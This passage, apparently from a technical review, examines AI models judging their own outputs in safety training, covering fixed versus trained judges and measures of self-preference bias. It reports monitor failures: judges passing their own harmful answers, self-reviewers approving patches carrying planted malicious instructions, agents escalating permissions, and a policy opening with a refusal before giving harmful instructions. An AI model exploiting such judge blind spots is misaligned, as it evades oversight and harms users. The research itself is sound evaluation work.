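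The output-quality results show no clear difference between the two judges. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.0% and 51.3% are indistinguishable from each other and from 50%. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following didn't change either. If the policies changed this little, the changing judge was probably still almost the same model as the fixed one, so the experiment had little chance of showing what happens when the two become more different. Stranges and Yang expected the fixed judge to make training more stable, which they treat as a hypothesis. None of their tests concerned safety.

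### A moving judge backed by software tests

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, got better results from a changing self-judge by giving it much less to decide. They trained Qwen3 models to fix bugs in real software, with eight attempts per task. Automated tests decide which attempts pass. The current policy then compares pairs of failed attempts and picks the one that made more useful progress. It sees the correct fix only while judging.

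A passing attempt earns a reward of 1, and the judge's comparisons can raise or lower a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can't outscore a successful one however bad the judge's verdicts are. After 400 training steps, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, compared with 32.1% with test results alone. In a shorter run, random adjustments of the same size didn't help, so the judge's comparisons contained useful information.

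Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues had an outside model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the comparisons. They measured agreement by macro F1, which averages an accuracy-like score for each of the two verdicts and is about 0.5 for random guessing. Agreement stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 for most of training and declined at later checkpoints.

That decline could mean the judge was getting worse, but the comparisons came from the current policy each time, and its remaining failures may have become harder to rank as it improved. Having a frozen copy judge the same pairs would help tell these explanations apart, but Wu and colleagues report no such test. Kimi K2.5 also makes mistakes, so the agreement score doesn't directly measure accuracy.

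This setup is hard to copy in safety training, because there is no test suite for harmlessness. The self-judge's verdict is usually the main reward, so nothing limits the damage from a wrong one. Even the effect of the 0.15 cap depends on the algorithm. Wu and colleagues compare each reward with the average of the others and don't divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, which does divide by it, if all eight attempts failed and the judge gave four of them +0.15 and four −0.15, the advantages would be +1 and −1. These are as large as if four had passed the tests and four had failed.

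### The case for training the judge

A frozen judge can't learn, so its scores stop giving useful guidance once the policy's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. The policy also moves away from the kind of answers used to test the judge. A developer might find before training that the judge passes only 5% of harmful answers, but that figure describes answers from the starting policy. If the policy later learns to open with a refusal and then give harmful instructions anyway, the 5% figure is a poor guide to how often the judge will catch it.

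Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, make this argument for critics, models that write advice on how to improve an attempt. Early in training the policy makes crude mistakes and general hints are enough, but later mistakes are subtler and harder to locate. They report that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as the policy improved, so they train both together and reward the critic for how much its advice raises a separately measured score. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes the same case and alternates between updating the critic and the policy. These critics advise the policy but don't set its reward, so their advice may just be useless when it is out of date, whereas an out-of-date judge can reward the wrong answers.

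Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) offer a more relevant comparison in *J-Zero*, where they ran the same system with a frozen judge and with a trained one. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes tasks, another answers them, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. The system did about as well with the frozen judge as with the trained one for three rounds. After that, it levelled off with the frozen judge but kept improving through round ten with the trained one.

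| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Training with the frozen judge still produced about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. For a short run, the difference might not justify the extra work of updating the judge.

Chu and colleagues didn't let the judge learn from its own scores, because that could reinforce its biases. Instead, they trained it on pairs of answers ranked, independently of the judge, by how the system produced each one. For example, an answer from the model trained to answer tasks ranks above one from the model trained only to write them. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with that ranking 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. In another type of pair, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in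 a single attempt. Claude agreed with only 21% of those rankings in the first round, but with most of them from the fourth round on. Training the judge on these rankings still helped, even though they were often wrong.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *URPO*, training one model to answer and to judge in the same GRPO run. They describe the problem with a fixed judge as a "competence mismatch", in which the policy keeps improving but the judge it depends on doesn't. Their training data consists of mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, open-ended requests on which the model grades its own answers, and sets of answers that people or other models have already ranked. On the ranked sets, the model's reward is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The model doesn't grade its own answers for the first 100 steps, so that it has some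 skill as a judge before its grades are used as rewards.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the jointly trained policy scored 44.84 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, against 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate, frozen reward model. However, the frozen model wasn't a copy of the policy, and only the jointly trained policy learned directly from the ranked answers. Its advantage may come from that extra data rather than from a judge that improves.

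Lu and colleagues also tested the model as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. Their headline score of 85.15 is higher than the separate reward model's 83.55, but it comes from a run without open-ended requests, so the model never graded its own answers in training. A run with self-grading and ranked answers, but no mathematics or coding, scored 84.70.

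The most important result for safety training comes from the run without ranked answers, in which the model practised grading its own answers with no outside labels. The overall score fell to 62.39. The score on safety questions was 61.35, slightly below the 65.81 the model scored before any training and far below the 88.65 it scored when trained with both ranked answers and self-grading.

One compromise is to refresh the judge between rounds, which keeps the target fixed during each round but still allows corrections. *LegalEvolver* (2026) does this with the scoring criteria for a system that predicts court judgments. It holds the criteria fixed while the policy trains, revises them using the new policy's outputs, and stops when a separate, fixed measure stops improving. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which refitting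 the reward model between rounds raised success rates by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with keeping it fixed. The survey also warns that repeated revision can amplify errors in the reward without an independent reference.

Copying the policy's current weights into a safety judge may make the judge better adapted to the policy's current style, but it adds no new information about which answers are harmful. For a refresh to be worthwhile, the developer would need new answers from the current policy, labeled by people or an outside model. With only a few hundred such labels, it is probably better to keep the judge frozen and use the labels to measure its false-pass rate.

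## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge that passes too many harmful answers may favour its own writing, or it may be lenient with every author. To tell which, researchers have compared judges' verdicts with answer keys, with stronger judges' verdicts, with other judges' verdicts on the same answer, and with the same judge's treatment of other models' mistakes. The choice of comparison matters because a judge can look biased on one measure and fair on another.

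### Why counting wins misleads

The simplest measure is how often a judge ranks its own answer above another model's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer higher in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in 18.8%. These rates don't directly measure bias, since that would mean Opus 5 was extremely biased towards its own answers and Qwen3.8-27B was biased against its own.

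But the eight judges as a whole also ranked Opus 5's answers highest, with an average rank of 1.89 and first place in 69.3% of rankings. They ranked Qwen3.8-27B's answers lowest, with an average rank of 6.99. Most of the difference in win rates therefore probably reflects the quality of the answers.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* supports this with questions that have definite answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer.

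The same judge also picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. These figures look contradictory, but they have different denominators:

legitimate share = (times it picks its own answer and is right) / (times it picks its own answer)

harmful propensity = (times it picks its own answer and is wrong) / (times its own answer is wrong)

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another answer in 1,000 cases, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The judge's own answer is right in 960 cases, and it picks that answer in 950 of them. It also picks its own answer in 34 of the 40 cases where that answer is wrong. When the judge picks its own answer, it is therefore correct 96.5% of the time (950 of 984), even though it picks 85% of its own wrong answers.

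The harmful propensity matters more for safety training, because the reward does damage when the judge passes a bad answer. The legitimate share is high in this example mainly because the judge's own answers are usually right. If only 40 of the 1,000 answers were right and the judge behaved the same way, it would be correct in fewer than 5% of the cases where it chose its own answer. A policy that complies with nearly every version of some jailbreak would have a similarly low share of right answers on those prompts.

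### Subtracting the true win rate

With an answer key, researchers can correct the naive measure by subtracting the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserved to win:

bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often its own answer is really better)

Roytburg and colleagues use the probability that the judge assigns to each vote instead of counting votes, so a judge that assigns 60% probability to voting for its own answer contributes 0.6. The result equals the net bias introduced earlier.

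Chat and translation have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with the majority verdict of three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give them. They justify it with a simple model in which a judge's score for an answer is its quality plus a bias. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, then

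DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

where the logistic function σ turns a score difference into a probability.

The subtraction removes most but not all of the effect of quality, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) and less than 2 points when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3). DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between a judge whose answers were close in quality to the competing answers and one whose answers weren't.

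On 500 chat requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, and the win rate above 50% is not evidence of favouritism. Llama gave its own answers 50.0% and the gold judges gave them 45.5%, for a score of +4.5 points. Both gaps are small for a sample of 500.

When Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the half-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the score can't distinguish a small model that favours itself from one that can't tell which answer is better. A judge that tossed a coin would give its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if those answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without favouring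 its own answers.

The gold judges are also fallible. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%). For example, if a judge and the gold judges both favour long answers, the subtraction will cancel out that shared preference, so the score won't show it.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from incompetence and from differences in answer quality. They first tested 20 models on pairs of answers with a large quality gap and kept only the judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. They then used pairs of roughly equal quality and measured how much more often each judge picked its own answer than predicted by a baseline calculated without its answers. More capable models were often no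 less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased, which conflicts with the DBG results.

This approach depends on knowing which answers are equally good. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if its two answers' average scores were within 0.25 of each other. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, so many pairs counted as equal may not be. In a check that concentrated on close calls, the labels matched those of human experts 79.8% of the time.

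### The same answer, ranked by its author and by outsiders

Ansari and colleagues avoid comparing different answers. They take one answer and compare the rank its author gives it with the ranks the seven other judges give it:

rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the author)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the author ranks the answer closer to the top than outsiders do. Both are ranking the same answer, so how well a model writes doesn't count for or against it. The average difference was +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a possible seven.

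| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

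All eight judges favoured their own answers by this measure. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but they still counted as favouring them because outside judges ranked those answers even lower. Opus 5 had the highest win rate but only the fourth-largest rank bias.

The score bias is the same comparison using marks instead of ranks, and it sometimes gives the opposite result. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 marks less than outsiders did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marks everyone's answers strictly. Uniform strictness doesn't affect GRPO's updates, so ranks are probably the better measure for a judge that gives marks, though not for one that gives yes/no verdicts.

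The average of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a judge lifts its own answer. A judge that moves its own answer up one place also pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average. Outsiders' rankings are distorted in the same way, because outsiders also favour their own answers. Multiplying by 7/8 corrects for this and gives about 1.07 places.

The result doesn't depend on the marking scheme. When the judges ranked answers to 100 random questions without any criteria, the average bias was +1.26. The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, at +0.53 to +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. However, the outsiders' average is only a consensus among models. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases the author may have been right and the panel wrong.

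A judge's preference for a style can also produce rank bias. A model that prefers cautious answers will tend to write them and to rank them highly, whoever wrote them. Whether this counts as self-preference is partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters little in training when the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, because the policy starts out writing in the style the judge prefers.

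### Criteria that a program can check

*SIGMA* scores its answers by breaking each judgement into narrow yes/no questions, which might leave less room for bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check. One set came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, with 177 problems and 5,685 tests, where each criterion was whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Twelve models wrote answers, and each judged all the models' answers, including its own.

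For each author, they calculated the share of failed criteria that the judge marked as met. This is the false-pass rate, applied to single criteria instead of whole answers. Their measure of self-preference is

ratio = (judge's false-pass rate on its own answers) / (its average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers)

A judge that is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own gets a ratio of 1. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's family because, if the judge favoured them too, including them would lower the ratio and make the judge look fairer than it is.

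| Judge | IFEval ratio (95% interval) | LiveCodeBench ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) |
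| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

According to the paper's summary, judges "can be more than 50% more likely" to mark a failed criterion as passed when the answer is their own. This is a relative increase, for example from 10% to just over 15%, not a rise of 50 percentage points. The size of the increase varied by judge and task. On code, six of the twelve judges had ratios above 1.5, and eight were clearly above 1. On instruction following, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant, and the larger was 1.30.

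GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio can be large even when a judge passes few of its own failures, if it passes far fewer of other models'. A judge that passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20, but so does one that passes 4% and 80%, which would be a far worse source of reward. The interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats the tests as independent. A single bug can make a program fail many tests, so a few misjudged programs could account for much of the effect.

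Pombal and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5's rare mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. They grouped the answers by how often the twelve judges assessed them correctly and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 among the hardest answers, which isn't distinguishable from no bias, so difficulty seems to explain part of its original score.

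The test suggests that narrow criteria reduce bias less than you might hope. On IFEval, judges using narrow criteria were much less biased than judges choosing between two answers, but about as biased as judges giving one overall score. Asking about one criterion at a time, as *SIGMA*'s judge does, produced slightly more bias than asking about all of them together.

Safety criteria are rarely as clear as "no commas". The criteria in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, are more like safety criteria because they include matters such as tone and when to refer someone to emergency care. There is no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. Relative to how it rated models in general, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B did so by 11. The two Llama judges rated their own answers more harshly than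 others'. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals and for criteria that describe something an answer should not do, as many safety criteria do.

### How much of the bias is just bad judging?

Roytburg and colleagues argue that most of these measures are flawed. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, the question is often hard for it, and on hard questions it will sometimes pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

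Their baseline is the swap described earlier: they replace the judge's worse answer with one by another model that also got the question wrong, and calculate

excess = (probability of picking its own worse answer) − (probability of picking another model's worse answer)

where the alternative in both cases is the same better answer. If several models made mistakes, they average over them. A judge that guesses at random gets zero.

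The paper applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the preference that judges showed for their own worse answers. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Questions |
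|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 22.3% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | +10.3 | 45 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The first row explains the smallest Qwen model's puzzling DBG score of 41.7 points. The model chose its own worse chat answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers equally often, which is about what random guessing would produce. The score therefore almost certainly reflects an inability to tell better answers from worse ones rather than self-preference.

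The last row is more surprising, because Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference on news summaries. GPT-4 was biased against itself on this measure, picking its own worse summaries about half the time and other models' worse summaries about 70% of the time.

So the objection is right about much of the early evidence. But "89.6% explained" is easy to misread because it is an average in which results below zero cancel out results above it. Large models often keep a substantial bias. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were still about 20 points more likely to pick their own wrong answers to knowledge questions than wrong answers they hadn't written. The correction also changes how the judges rank. On code, Qwen2.5-72B looked like one of the less biased judges before the correction and was the most biased after it. The samples for the strongest models are small because those models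 make few mistakes.

The comparison also depends on the two worse answers being about equally bad, but the other model's mistake might be more or less obvious than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar but noisier results. The baseline could also remove too much. If some of the other models are related to the judge and the judge favours them too, the baseline counts that favouritism as ordinary error.

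The correction also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy, having the judge reason at length before deciding. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that judges reasoning this way are less likely to pick their own wrong answers. With the baseline applied, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

For a developer using a self-judge, the total number of bad answers that pass matters more than how many pass because of favouritism. A judge that accepts 62% of its own wrong answers is a poor source of reward even if it would also accept 43% of another model's. The breakdown still helps the developer choose a fix. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad on these questions, disguising the author's style won't help much, and the developer needs a more accurate judge.

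It isn't clear how far the objection applies to judgements of harm. In mathematics, a wrong answer is evidence that the model doesn't know the right one. A harmful answer is weaker evidence that the model can't recognise harm, because models often produce text they can correctly label as harmful. General incompetence might therefore explain less of a safety judge's mistakes than of a mathematics judge's, and favouritism or blind spots shared with the policy might explain more, but none of these experiments measured this.

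### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Anthropic has published tests of self-preference in judgements of safe behaviour. It often uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, and a reviewer that went easy on its own kind would make those reviews unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the test. The judge reads synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which include unacceptable actions such as escalating its own permissions or misleading the user. It scores how safe the behaviour is on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another developer's model, and the measure is

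label bias = (average score when the prompt names Claude) − (average score when it names another model)

A small model in the class of Claude Haiku wrote all the transcripts and did not serve as a judge. The test has four variants, depending on whether the system prompt identifies the judge as Claude and whether the judge can reason before scoring.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of the four variants. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

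Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 repeats the test. Opus 4.7 had a small but statistically significant bias, reaching 0.4 points in one variant, and Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias in any variant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published a month later, does not list this test, although its main behavioural audit used Mythos Preview as the judge.

These results are reassuring about labels, but a judge with no label bias could still give higher scores to text that resembles its own. The test can't detect this because the text is the same under both labels, so any effect of the writing cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Anthropic chose this design to avoid also testing whether the judge could identify its own work unprompted.

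Ansari and colleagues repeated the medical rankings on 200 of the questions with the authors' names visible. The average bias was +1.24 places with the names hidden and +1.15 with them shown. Since the bias was slightly larger without names, the judges must have been responding mainly to something in the answers themselves.

This limits what the label test can support. In the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.7 scored how well each model followed Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic cites the label test as a reason to think bias did not drive Opus 4.8's high scores. Anthropic also warns in the same passage that a model which reasons like its grader may get favourable scores for reasons unrelated to the constitution, a possibility the label test doesn't address.

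The label is even less relevant to a self-judge in training. Its prompt usually contains a request, an answer and some instructions, but no author's name. Every answer also comes from the policy, so a label would be the same for all of them and could not lead the judge to favour one answer over another in a group. The judge has to rely on the style of the answers, which varies.

Averaging can also obscure large errors on a few transcripts. A label bias of 0.4 could mean that every transcript gets 0.4 extra points, or that one in ten gets four extra points and the rest get none. The second case would be much worse for a yes/no reward if the transcripts that get extra points are the ones with unacceptable actions, because many failures could become passes.

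### How many harmful answers a safety test needs

A more relevant test for a safety judge would compare false-pass rates on real answers. Suppose human reviewers collect 100 harmful answers written by the judge's own model and 100 written by an unrelated model. Without being told which model wrote each answer, the judge passes 18 of the first set and 10 of the second. The difference is 8 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.8, or "80% more likely" in the wording of the rubric study.

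With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. Its standard error is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. The data are consistent with no self-preference, and also with a judge that passes far more of its own harmful answers than another model's.

To narrow the interval to 4 points either way, the number of answers needed from each model is

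n = 1.96² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.04² ≈ 570

That is 1,140 harmful answers in total that people have to read and label. If both models answer the same requests, a paired analysis can reduce the number somewhat, because some requests will produce answers that are easy or hard to judge whichever model writes them.

A difference of 8 percentage points in the judge's false-pass rate would be worth detecting. If all eight of the policy's answers to a hard prompt are harmful and the judge makes its mistakes independently, the chance that it passes at least one is 57% with a false-pass rate of 10% and 80% with a rate of 18%. If only one answer passes, it gets the largest possible advantage.

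Even 570 answers from each model would not show that favouritism caused the difference. The judge's own model may write harmful answers that are harder to recognise, for example because it surrounds the instructions with more warnings. One way to check is to give both sets of answers to an outside judge. If the outside judge passes 15% of the answers from the self-judge's model and 9% of those from the other model, then 6 of the 8 points probably come from the answers and only 2 are specific to the self-judge. Estimating those 2 points accurately requires even more answers, unless the two judges tend to make the same mistakes.

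## Why judges favour familiar text, and what that does to the reward

There are several reasons a judge may pass more of its own model's harmful answers than an outside judge does. It may recognise the text as its own. It may give high scores to any text whose wording it finds probable, whoever wrote it. It may also be more lenient when the prompt presents the answer as its own earlier output. The reason matters in training because every answer in a GRPO group comes from the policy. A bias that raises all of the policy's scores equally has no effect, but one that depends on wording can change which answers the policy learns to write.

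### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They use "recognise" to mean only that a model, when asked which text it wrote, picks the right one more often than chance. Without any training for the task, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own news summaries from those written by two other models and by people.

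"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether recognition drives preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Their accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. To check whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, the paper also trained copies on unrelated properties of the text, such as its length or number of vowels. Among these copies too, those that recognised their own text better preferred it more. The training also hadn't simply improved the summaries, since the judges slightly preferred those written before it.

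The correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the cause. Both scores measure the model's confidence in its choice, and fine-tuning raised that confidence, which could account for part of the link. Llama 2 also reversed its preference 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, so its choices depended little on what the summaries said. And since Roytburg and colleagues attribute most measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, it isn't clear how much real self-preference there was to explain.

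Pombal and colleagues found a stronger link in code. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. When a judge recognised its own faulty code, it was 1.88 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed as it was for unrelated models' code. When it didn't recognise its own code, the ratio was 0.72, so it was stricter with that code than with unrelated models' code. The gap was much smaller for instruction following (1.16 against 1.09). The result for code fits the recognition account, but a judge might also be more likely to claim code that looks correct to it. In that case, judging the code correct would explain both the claim of authorship and the false pass.

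### Preferring probable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation in which authorship plays no part. Models may favour familiar text, and their own text is usually the most familiar. They measure familiarity by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The lower an answer's perplexity, the more predictable its text is to the model. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

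One study used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and calculated each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more familiar to the judge. Four of the six judges in the main test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured familiar answers more than people did.

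Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference of the models they measured. The main test therefore covered mostly small, early chat models, several of which had shown little self-preference. They also didn't change the perplexity of any answer, so the judges may have favoured low-perplexity answers for other qualities, such as being plainer or more conventional.

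If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own answers and equally familiar answers by others alike. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting answers into quarters by perplexity. In the most familiar quarter of the code, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). This suggests that familiarity isn't the only cause, but the matching is coarse, and the judge's own code may still have been the most familiar within that quarter. The ratio also varied with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.32 for the longest.

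### When the answer appears in the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the text fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presents an action or a piece of code in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the comparison, the same text appears in the model's own turn, and the model rates it in that turn or the next.

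GPT-5's ratings of its own code show the effect. When it rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a patch that passed the software tests above one that failed them about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single turn, mostly because it rated faulty patches higher. In another setting, a model reviewing code in its own conversation was five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out malicious instructions planted in the source files.

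Stating who wrote the patch had little effect on the average ratings, which usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the rater, to another model or to nobody. The position effect also disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code presented as its own. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on the model having written the text, which suggests some form of recognition. But in tests with risky computer actions, models gave lower risk ratings to actions in their own turn even though they hadn't generated them.

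A self-judge in safety training normally avoids this problem because it receives the request and the answer in a new prompt. Asking for the verdict as a follow-up question in the policy's own conversation would avoid processing the conversation again, but the saving wouldn't be worth the risk of bias. Khullar and colleagues found that moving the text to a new conversation largely removed the bias, while more reasoning didn't reliably do so.

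### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen to the judge's leniency:

| Change to the test | If recognition is the cause | If familiar wording is the cause | If position in the conversation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the judge's answer with an equally probable one by another model | Leniency falls, unless the judge mistakes the answer for its own | Leniency stays | Leniency stays if the position stays |
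| Reword the judge's own answer in an unusual way | Leniency falls if the judge no longer recognises it | Leniency falls | Leniency stays |
| Move the same answer from the user's turn to the judge's own turn | Little change | Little change | Leniency rises |

Many experiments can't separate the effects of recognition and familiarity because they change both. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to weaker recognition. But an unexpected synonym also makes the text less probable to the judge, so a preference for familiar text could also explain the result.

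In a more informative experiment, Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If self-preference came from recognising style or from familiarity, it should have fallen, but it rose. Without the difference in style, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with and to identify it as their own. Mahbub and Feng call this *shared belief*. If a self-judge shares the policy's mistaken belief that some instructions are harmless, changing the wording won't help.

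Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using the judges' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times, and then scored all 300 selections. The models' tastes were consistent enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference among the eight judges that used the scale properly (an estimated 0.003 points on a seven-point scale). Including the other two judges raised the estimate to 0.18, but that result wasn't robust to letting the effect vary between judges.

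This suggests that blind self-preference depends largely on wording, and that similar taste isn't enough to produce it. It doesn't show whether the wording works through recognition or familiarity, because both were missing. Judges still scored selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

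A better test for a safety judge would pair harmful answers from the policy with harmful answers from another model, matched so that the judge assigns both about the same probability. The judge would assess each answer's safety in one prompt and its authorship in another. If it passed the policy's answers more often than the other model's, but only when it recognised them as its own, familiarity alone couldn't explain the difference. None of these studies ran this test on harmful answers.

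These causes probably overlap. Low perplexity may be one of the cues a model uses to recognise its own text, and text that a model agrees with tends to be familiar to it.

### What remains when every answer comes from the policy

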